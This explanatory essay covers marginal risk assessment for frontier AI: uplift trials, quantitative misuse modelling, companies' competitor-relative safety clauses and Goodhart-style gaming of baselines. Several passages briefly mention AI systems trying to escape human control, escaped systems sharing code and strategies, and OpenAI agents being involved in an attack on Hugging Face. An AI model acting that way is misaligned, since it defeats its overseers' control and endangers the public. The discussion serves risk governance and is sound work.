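A hundred thousand donors giving $10,000 each would together spend as much as the government and save 80,000 lives in expectation. Yet by applying the threshold, each of them would conclude that their own donation does nothing. Kosonen gives a sharper example, in which an asteroid is about to hit the Earth. Five million crews can each fire at it, at a small cost, with an independent 1 in a million chance of knocking it off course. The Earth has a 99.3% chance of surviving if they all fire, but if they all ignore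 chances as small as 1 in a million, nobody fires and everyone dies.

Kosonen reports that Monton deals with repeated risks by judging a person's similar choices together. That would help if one engineer approved every component in Parfit's reactors, but not if a thousand engineers approved a few each. Defenders of a threshold could extend the idea by asking whether the whole group has a reasonable chance of making a difference. Kosonen argues that they still couldn't dismiss research on extinction, because the field as a whole would pass the threshold. If they instead judged each person's choices separately, their rule would imply that the crews should let the asteroid hit.

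Grouping has its own problems. Somebody has to decide whether the group includes future generations or people in other countries working on similar problems. What a crew should do would also depend on how many other crews exist. But grouping distinguishes research from a mugging. However many people pay the man from the Seventh Dimension, their combined chance of a reward stays tiny, because all of them depend on his having magical powers. The combined chance grows only if the contributions are at least partly independent, as they are for the crews. If an entire field relies on one assumption with a 1 in a billion chance of being true, adding researchers can't raise its chance of success above 1 in a billion.

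In the comments on Thornley's post, one commenter said that arguments about AI risk are usually about what society or a government should do. Another participant accepted that a high risk makes it plausible that a government could do something about it, but called the same inference for an individual "way too doubtful" to leave unstated.

A person deciding whether to join a group should consider the difference she would make, not the group's total effect. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water, whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. A fifth person could join them and claim a fifth of the credit, equivalent to saving twenty lives, or go elsewhere and save ten people alone. She should go elsewhere, because the miners will survive without her. Likewise, a scientist choosing a career should ask what would change if she joined the field, while a government deciding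 whether to fund the field should ask what the whole programme would change. Neither needs a threshold below which a change in probability doesn't count.

### Too small to count, or worth less than the alternative

The funder may still have a good reason to turn the research down. On the figures in the table, malaria nets save about three times as many people alive today as AI safety does for the same money. This holds whether the donor, the foundation or the government pays, whereas the result of applying the threshold changes when the government pays. A funder who chooses nets for this reason still counts the tiny reduction in risk at its full value.

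Kosonen's figures for other dangers favor nets far more heavily. A $10,000 donation to pandemic work lowers the chance of extinction from a pandemic over the next century by about 1 in 50 trillion. The same donation to the search for asteroids lowers the chance of extinction from an asteroid by about 1 in 33,000 trillion. Counting only people alive today, spending the money on nets saves roughly 16,000 times as many lives as the pandemic work and ten million times as many as the asteroid search.

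But the result depends on the inputs. AI researchers in the survey that Kosonen cites gave a median estimate of 5% for an outcome as bad as extinction, fifty times the figure behind the table. If the money cuts that risk by the same fraction, $10,000 spent on AI safety saves 40 lives in expectation, far more than it would save if spent on nets. Counting future people can also reverse the result, although how much they add depends on the other dangers they would face, as in Thorstad's model. Someone who says only that the chance is too small to count would have no reason to look at any of these numbers.

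The comparison with nets also doesn't justify research that adds risk. If an experiment raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, it causes 800 deaths in expectation, whatever else the money could have bought. The people who want to run it have to show that its benefits outweigh those expected deaths.

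## Measuring the risk one technology adds

Weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers requires an estimate of how much danger it adds. AI companies increasingly get this estimate from marginal risk analysis, which judges a technology by the risk it adds to a chosen comparison case, not by its total risk. The idea is older than AI. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) cite one principle in European transport regulation that a new system must not be more dangerous than the best existing ones.

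People who use the method usually call the comparison case a "baseline", but it may differ from the baseline risk defined earlier, the risk without the technology. For a new AI model, the comparison case could be a world with no AI or a world that already has several equally capable models.

### Why measure added risk

Williams and colleagues say that added risk is generally easier to measure than total risk. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating their absolute probability, but one can still compare the risk with and without a new model. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, describe a similar problem in ordinary workplaces. An organisation that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often can't find out how many mistakes either one makes, especially if everyone has long assumed that the old process is safe.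 Chen, Ma and colleagues propose assessing the difference between the two instead.

The framework in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) helped bring this approach into AI policy. The paper gives a different reason for using it. A language model can provide accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and researchers who don't say what they are comparing the model with can reach opposite conclusions from the same facts.

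Researchers can sometimes estimate the proportion by which a technology raises the risk of catastrophe without knowing the baseline risk. Suppose *n* people attempt a certain kind of attack each year, each attempt succeeds with probability *s*, and each success has a chance *h* of becoming a catastrophe. If the risk is small, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year is about *n* × *s* × *h*. Nobody knows *n* or *h* well. But researchers can estimate how a new tool changes *s* by giving it to one group of volunteers, withholding it from another, and comparing how often each group completes a harmless version of the task. If the tool raises *s* from 1% to 2% and changes nothing else, it doubles the risk, whatever *n* and *h* are.

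That doubling is only the relative effect. The marginal effect is *nh* × 1%, which still depends on *n* and *h*, and nobody knows either number. With ten attempts a year and a 1 in 100 chance that a success becomes a catastrophe, the tool adds 1 in 1,000 to the annual risk. With one attempt a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance, it adds 1 in a million. For this reason, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) says that developers should state the increase in absolute terms. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means many more extra deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

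The method makes the relative effect easier to measure, which is enough for some decisions. A developer choosing between two versions of the same tool can pick the one that helps attackers less, since *n* and *h* are probably about the same for both. But deciding whether either version is safe enough to release still requires an estimate of the baseline risk.

### Six steps for assessing misuse

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework for open foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. A developer can't recall the weights after releasing them or monitor what people do with them. The framework has six steps, and one of their examples is using such models to find security flaws in software automatically.

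1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. Here they range from lone hackers to states, and they want flaws that they can use to break into other people's systems.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models. Attackers have had automated tools for finding flaws for years. They also have a natural advantage, because they need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to deal with all of them.
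3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders can run the same tools on their own software and fix what they find. They also protect systems in several layers, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models. They also doubted that closed models, which people can use only through the developer, would be much safer. Looking for flaws is a normal part of security work, so a developer can't easily tell which users mean harm.
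5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against any new risk. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools, will invest in using them, and won't face a dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence as models improve.

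Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in this case, but they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long been able to make such images with editing software, but open models made it much easier for those without special skills, and the available defences were weak. The same six steps can lead to very different answers, depending on what people could already do and how well others could stop them.

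The conclusion about software flaws was weaker than it may sound. A lack of evidence of successful misuse doesn't show that misuse is rare, particularly when attackers have good reason to hide their methods. The conclusion also depended on the assumptions in the last step and on models that are now old. By the end of 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) described cybersecurity as a field where AI was already increasing the risk. That claim covers AI in general, not only open models, so it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier conclusion, which is nonetheless no longer a reliable description of the present.

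The framework is also useful for checking other people's claims. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found that six had left at least one step incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but isn't enough by itself to show that open models have increased the danger to society.

They also acknowledged what the framework leaves out. It covers known kinds of misuse, so it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over. The framework doesn't weigh the risk of releasing a model against the benefits, or count what society loses if the developer keeps the model private, so a developer who has completed all six steps still has to decide whether to release the model.

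### Choosing the comparison case

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise developers to judge whether an increase in risk is minimal or substantial by comparing it with "appropriate base cases". It is often unclear which case is appropriate. A developer could compare a new model with no AI at all, with the AI of some past year, with its own previous model, or with a rival's model. Kapoor and colleagues add a comparison between releasing a model openly and releasing it under restrictions. They warn against assuming that the restrictions work, because users sometimes get around them.

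In the following invented example, a new model would bring the annual risk of a certain kind of attack to 0.50%. Each row gives a different assumption about the best tools attackers would have without the new model.

| Comparison case | Annual risk in that case | Added by the new model | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.10% | 0.40 percentage points | 400% |
| AI of 2023 | 0.12% | 0.38 points | 317% |
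| The developer's previous model | 0.45% | 0.05 points | 11% |
| A rival's current model | 0.49% | 0.01 points | 2% |

The developer could truthfully report that its model makes the attack five times as likely or that it makes almost no difference, even though the model and the attackers are the same in every row.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If a rival's model is already on sale and will stay on sale, releasing the new one adds 0.01 points. A developer deciding only about its own model needs to know this marginal effect. A government's decision about whether any company may sell models this capable changes the risk by nearly 0.4 points. Similarly, in the example of three developers racing to build a superintelligence, one developer's withdrawal barely reduced a risk that would have vanished if all three had stopped.

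The smallest figure can also change after the developer decides. If the rival withdraws its model and the developer has already retired its own previous one, attackers without access to the new model would have only the AI of 2023. The new model would then add 0.38 points of risk, although the model itself had not changed. If the rival had published its model's weights, it could not withdraw them, so the smallest figure would be less likely to change.

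Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, sort the choices into two types. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the available models that do most to increase the risk. In the invented example, the top two rows are pre-AI and the bottom row is post-AI. The developer's previous model would be a post-AI baseline only if no other available model were more dangerous. (The name "pre-AI" is a little loose, since people could already use capable chatbots in 2023.)

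Alaga and Chen reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that developers didn't consistently specify which type of added risk they meant. They recommend that developers do so. Otherwise, a reader of a safety report can't tell whether "little added risk" means that the model is nearly harmless or that it is about as dangerous as its competitors.

According to a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, a comparison fixed at a past date is consistent and gives a clear standard. But the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so an old comparison gradually stops describing the threats people face. The report says that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 comparison when it first assessed a model's risk, before taking safeguards into account, whereas Microsoft compared its models with the tools and information currently available, including open models.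 Some companies' policies also let them consider rivals' safeguards when setting their own.

Koessler and colleagues ask whether comparisons with current AI should include the developer's own systems or only those of its competitors. If no rival had a comparable model, the developer in the example would report an increase of 0.05 points by counting its previous model, or 0.38 points by leaving it out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use a variety of comparison cases.

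### Estimating each step with and without AI

Murray and colleagues, most of them at the organisation SaferAI, propose a method that produces a numerical estimate, unlike the six-step framework, which only lists what an analyst should consider. They describe a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware, and divide it into the number of groups, the attempts each group makes in a year, the steps an attack requires, and the damage a successful attack causes. They estimate each part assuming the attackers don't use AI, then assuming they do, and calculate the total for each case.

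Here is a simplified version with invented numbers:

| Part of the scenario | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making attacks | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance of getting into the victim's network | 50% | 60% |
| Chance of then avoiding detection | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that the victim then pays | 10% | 10% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1.1 million |
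| Expected damage each year | $10 million | $47.5 million |

AI adds $37.5 million a year in damage. It at most doubles any single part, but the parts multiply, so the total rises almost fivefold. Looking only at how much AI helps with one step would miss most of the effect. The table also suggests where defences would help. Halving the chance that victims pay, for instance by helping them keep better backups, would halve the damage in both columns.

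Murray and colleagues base their estimates for the case without AI on historical rates, case studies and reports of past incidents. To estimate the effect of AI, they start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI systems. They rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts conditional questions. For example, if a certain task is the hardest coding task a model can solve, how likely is a criminal group with that model to succeed in developing malicious software?

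Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range, discusses the answers with the others, and then revises them. A computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges and recalculates the total damage, which gives a range instead of a single figure. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so Murray and colleagues also experiment with using language models in place of the experts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, applies the method to scenarios that include phishing, data theft and ransomware.

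Murray and colleagues sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the check involved only one person, and catching planted errors doesn't show that the genuine estimates were accurate. A stronger test would compare predictions with events. One of their models predicts that once AI systems master a certain benchmark, ransomware attacks will rise enough for security firms to notice. If that rise doesn't appear, they will have good reason to revise the model.

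The paper lists several weaknesses in this approach. The method may underestimate the total damage if a few extreme attacks cause most of it, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average. It doesn't link the number of attackers to their chance of success, although more people would probably try if attacks worked more often. It also favours scenarios that resemble past attacks. Because each scenario needs so much detail, the method covers only some of them, so it doesn't give the total risk, which a decision-maker would ideally want.

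The risk without AI will also get harder to estimate. Historical data can serve as a baseline only while few attackers use AI. Once most of them do, new data will include its effects, and analysts will have to infer what would have happened without it.

### When there is nothing to subtract

Murray and colleagues say that the calculation works somewhat differently for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because there is no baseline. They don't elaborate, but unlike ransomware, which existed before modern AI, loss of control can't happen without an AI system. The baseline risk is therefore zero, as it was for mirror bacteria, so the added risk is the same as the total risk. Switching to marginal risk doesn't help an analyst who found total risk too hard to estimate.

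Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend marginal risk mainly for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, and not for new dangers, such as AI systems going rogue. One could still compare a new model with an older one that carries some risk of its own, but the two may differ in unknown ways. In the earlier example, *n* and *h* cancelled because the same attackers would face the same world with or without the tool. With loss of control, the main unknown may be whether a model would try to escape human control, and that could change from one model to the next.

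Murray and colleagues believe their method can be adapted to a loss of control, because that can also be divided into steps. So far they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. For a loss of control, they would have no historical rates to start from, and nearly every number would rest on judgement.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

With misuse, researchers can sometimes measure one of the steps directly by testing for uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with not having it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. This is the trial by the nonprofit Active Site whose results surprised forecasters.

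The trial had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 sessions of four hours each and worked alone on a set of laboratory tasks. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before a random draw assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

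The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Roughly speaking, the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters, leaving it unchanged, or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If the internet group's rate were exactly 6.6%, the interval would allow a success rate with AI of 1.6% to 17%.

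The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the AI group had finished and two fewer in the internet group, the rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and AI would have appeared to double the chance of success. If the tasks had been much easier and 40 people in the AI group and 50 in the internet group had succeeded, the ratio would still have been 0.79, but the interval would have run only from about 0.6 to 1.03. That would have ruled out all but a very small benefit from AI.

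Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They calculate that, at the much lower success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A statistically insignificant result from this trial is therefore poor evidence that AI gave no help.

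The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered. But other evidence also suggests a modest benefit. The researchers tracked progress at 22 points across four of the tasks, and at 21 of those points a larger share of the AI group had got that far.

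Together, these results make a tenfold uplift very unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models, but a doubling remains quite possible. The trial used a pre-AI comparison, so it can't show how much a new model adds to what attackers could already do with an older one. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so success in the trial doesn't show that they could carry out an attack. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and more practised users could do better.

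The trial is also a reason to be cautious about estimating uplift from benchmarks. Language models had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge, yet participants often struggled to get accurate answers from them, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. Experts who turn test scores into estimates of uplift, as the SaferAI method requires, could overestimate it too. Murray and colleagues agree that trials give fuller evidence, but they prefer benchmarks because trials are expensive and soon out of date. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, when the models they had tested were no longer the newest.

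## What happens when added risk becomes the standard for release

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about British monetary policy in 1975. A hospital that has to see every emergency patient within four hours of arrival may treat people faster, or it may keep ambulances waiting outside so that the clock starts later. Both reduce the recorded waiting time, but only treating people faster helps the patients.

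An AI company that may release a model only if it adds little risk is in a similar position. It can lower the estimated added risk by making the model safer, but also by releasing the same abilities in smaller steps, choosing a riskier comparison case, or waiting until a competitor has released something just as dangerous. The baseline estimate can also be skewed, because anyone who needs a low added-risk figure to get approval has a reason to produce one.

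### How small increases add up

Suppose companies may release any model that adds at most 0.05 percentage points to the annual risk of a certain kind of attack, compared with the best models already available. The risk was 0.10% with the tools of 2023. Two companies then take turns releasing slightly more capable models.

| Release | Annual risk afterwards | Added to the latest models | Added to the tools of 2023 |
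|---|---|---|---|
| First company's model | 0.14% | 0.04 points | 0.04 points |
| Rival's model | 0.18% | 0.04 points | 0.08 points |
| First company's next model | 0.22% | 0.04 points | 0.12 points |
| Rival's next model | 0.26% | 0.04 points | 0.16 points |

Every release passes because each one raises the baseline for the next. If every release were compared with 2023 instead, only the first would pass. A model that raised the risk from 0.10% to 0.26% in one step would also fail, although attackers would end up with the same tools. A stricter limit of 0.02 percentage points wouldn't help much, since the companies could halve the size of each step and release twice as often.

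In their brief for GovAI, Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Each company can reasonably judge that its own contribution is small, while the total may rise unnoticed unless a regulator or some other body monitors it. Conventional risk management has some protection against this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes a process in which an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable before judging its product by that criterion. When added risk is instead measured against a baseline that changes with every release, the criterion changes too.

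Small steps give defenders time to adapt, and they let a company discover an unexpected danger before it has released something much worse. That is a good reason to release gradually and watch what happens, but it doesn't justify judging each step without counting the risk added by earlier ones.

The number of companies also matters. If ten developers each add an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, the total is 9.6%. If each instead raises the existing risk by 1% of its level, the ten together raise it by 10.5%, and if they do so every month, the risk more than triples in a year. A limit on how fast each company may add risk would slow this growth, but all ten could still add the full amount allowed, so the limit has to apply to their combined total.

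Small increases are also hard to detect. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task. A trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%, and about 31,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 5.5%. The Active Site trial had 153 people altogether. A company could therefore release seven models in a row that each raise the success rate by a tenth, bringing it to 9.7%, and truthfully report after every trial that it had found no significant increase.

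### Matching a less careful rival

At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models, according to Williams and colleagues. The idea has some appeal because a company may see little reason to pay for strong safeguards if dangerous users can switch to an equally capable model with weak ones.

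To act on this, the company has to establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards wouldn't raise the total risk. The first two are hard to establish because companies rely partly on what their rivals publish, which may be incomplete or exaggerated, and can't see every safeguard from outside. Even their own models can be hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them.

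A company that relaxes its safeguards when it finds a less cautious rival can often be mistaken, even if its assessments are fairly accurate. Suppose it checks its rivals 100 times, and on 10 of those occasions a rival has an equally capable and less protected model. If the company's assessment is right nine times out of ten, whether or not such a model exists, it will correctly find one 9 times and wrongly find one 9 times. Half of its decisions to relax would then rest on a mistake, and that share could be higher if the company is swayed by the money it would save.

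Even if the company has its facts right, Williams and colleagues argue that relaxing its safeguards would leave the total risk of misuse unchanged only under three conditions. Bad actors must know about the rival's model, they must be able to switch to it easily, and using both models together must not help them further. The brief rates the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

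Suppose one company's model has safeguards and a rival's does not, and that 100 would-be attackers each have a 20% chance of succeeding with the unprotected model and a 2% chance with the protected one. If they all know about the rival's model and switch to it, about 20 succeed whether or not the first company keeps its safeguards. But if 60 of them stay with the first company's model because it is better known or easier to use, only about 9 of the 100 succeed while the safeguards are in place. Removing the safeguards raises that number to 20, or to 30 if the two models have different strengths and attackers who combine them succeed 30% of the time.

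The argument is weaker for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice or encouraging a suicidal person. The victims aren't looking for the least protected model, so the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a rival's lax model has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them, or 10 people. A company with 100 million users and safeguards ten times as good also harms 10. If it weakens its safeguards to match its rival's, it harms 100, and the total rises from 20 to 110.

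Loss of control is worse still, because a second poorly controlled model nearly doubles a small risk, just as a second careless laboratory would. Williams and colleagues add that two escaped systems might interact, for instance by exchanging code and strategies, in ways that make them harder to stop than either would be alone.

Matching also lets the least careful company set the standard. Suppose the safeguards of five companies let through 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40% of dangerous requests, and each company receives the same number. On average, 11.6% get through. If the other four lower their safeguards to match the last company's, 40% get through. One company's decision has then more than tripled the number of dangerous requests that succeed, mostly through other companies' models.

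### What the companies have written

Anthropic first made allowance for competitors' behavior in 2023, when it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any developer that passed one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, but it still presented the policy as an absolute limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels".

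Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own, because the risk to society depends on many developers. The table compares the policy's clause on marginal risk with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

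| Company and version | When the clause applies | What the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by comparison with other AI systems | A report on how rivals compare, how far this affected the decision, the benefits of continuing, and efforts to raise awareness and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report |
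| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that another developer has a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards | A judgement that relaxing won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, a public announcement, safeguards that remain stronger than the rival's, and evidence that they are |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Google DeepMind is deciding whether the risk of misuse that remains after safeguards is acceptable | Nothing specific to the comparison |

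Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy make the final decision on most risk reports. Requiring approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, therefore makes a marginal argument harder to use quietly. Anthropic also promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Its threshold for help with new biological weapons is measured against a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't change with each release.

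A weakness of the extra approval is that Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the comparison played a major role. Outside review is required only when a model could automate or dramatically speed up AI research and the company has removed important information from the public report. The trust can ask for a review in other cases.

OpenAI sets the strictest written conditions for relaxing its safeguards. One is a promise to stay more protective than the laxer rival. Companies that all make this promise can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another, because none of them could use the clause to become the least careful. Their safeguards could still weaken a lot. In the example with five companies, the four careful ones could let through 39% of dangerous requests and still be more protective than the fifth. OpenAI's condition about overall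 risk should rule that out if attackers use all five models, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

The same framework also allows comparison without these conditions. When OpenAI's internal safety group decides whether a new model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. A high baseline could therefore influence how much protection the group demands in the first place, and OpenAI would have no reduction to announce.

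Google DeepMind is the most direct, saying that if other available models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It also considers factors such as how well its own safeguards work and how often similar harm has happened before. For models that could speed up AI research, the corresponding passage makes this comparison only in deciding how well to protect the weights from theft, where security may be adequate if it matches what other companies apply to similar models. If every company reasoned this way, they could all have poor security and consider it adequate. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticizes the company for still relying on its own judgement with little accountability to outsiders.

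Meta took the added-risk standard furthest in its framework of February 2025. Williams and colleagues report that a model reached Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Read literally, the rule means that if two companies release models that each make the same attack possible, neither model is critical. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule.

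These texts may not last long. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed an approach extending beyond its current framework. It was still using that framework in September, when it gave a model its highest danger rating for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes protections from training to release, including isolated test environments and monitoring. Anthropic is considering changes to preserve human control over the development of new models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

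### Whether one company's restraint would help

One prominent critic of the marginal risk standard regards it as an excuse. People don't normally accept "everyone else is doing it" from someone who is endangering lives, and a laboratory that might start a pandemic is still to blame even if another laboratory is equally careless. On this view, companies should agree not to build any system that poses an unacceptable risk.

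Practice in other fields mostly supports the critic. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They find similar reasoning in biology, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already study may seem to add little risk, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

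Courts in some countries also reject the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. The brief describes a hypothetical worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have exposed him to enough asbestos to cause his cancer. No single mine was necessary for his illness, but some courts would still hold all five liable.

A reader of the critic's argument objected that nobody at Anthropic defends its work this way. People there think the company's presence improves the odds of a good outcome, which is a claim about benefits rather than a small share of the blame. The critic replied that the target was the concept's growing place in official policy. Both points are fair, because Anthropic now has a formal procedure for marginal arguments but mainly justifies the change on other grounds. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least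 careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't yet arisen.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi reproduces a shorter version of this reply from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, who says the company commented, "you can't do safety from second place".

This reply supports staying in the race much better than it supports relaxing a particular safeguard. Suppose a safeguard lowers the risk from a company's own models by 1 percentage point, but has a 10% chance of making the company lose its lead, which would raise the total risk by 4 points. On average, the safeguard still lowers the total risk by 0.6 points. Dropping it would make the world safer only if keeping it had more than a 25% chance of making the company lose its lead. The figure of 4 points also depends on the company's belief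 that it is much more careful than whoever would overtake it.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It did so after its agents were involved in an attack on the company Hugging Face, and after signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. On 1 September it described the safeguards for Astra's release. So a leading company can accept a short delay and use substantial computing power for monitoring and still stay competitive. But two weeks is too short to show what would happen in a year-long pause, and OpenAI was responding to a danger that its own systems had created.

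The reply also assumes that the other companies' behaviour is fixed. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both have strong safeguards, but neither wants to be the only one that does. Neither has a reason to change its safeguards while the other's stay the same, so the same preferences can lead to safety or danger, depending on whether both start with strong safeguards or weak ones.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under its old policy, Anthropic planned for strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. If it has a clear lead, it promises to delay development for as long as necessary to show that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it believes that its lead is still significant.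 It has kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a serious effort to match any better ones that a rival introduces at a similar cost.

A single careless rival was enough to trigger the exception to Anthropic's old promise to pause, so Williams and Freund doubt that it would ever have paused. Keeping both the promise and the exception, they argue, would have given Anthropic an incentive to claim that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. They conclude that it is better to be honest about the constraints, though they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. They also note that a pause would have been a sacrifice, so it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends the release won't have the same effect.

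Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic, but the two sides agree about more than their tone suggests. Anthropic says the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for outside bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers, which implies that marginal reasoning by each company isn't enough. As Williams and Freund point out, a company that says only collective action can keep the risk low should be pushing hard for regulation. They think Anthropic has done less than its own reasoning calls for.

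### When the baseline estimate becomes the target

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart after launch, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), that described how NASA had estimated the danger. Estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman observed that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

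Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 might be fairer for mature designs, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew and that, because the Shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wasn't sure whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they were reporting the figure the programme needed as an estimate.

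The Shuttle's own record couldn't have shown which estimate was right before Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, there was still a 79% chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed. By the time the programme ended in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 39% at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, and about 1 in a million at a risk of 1 in 100,000.

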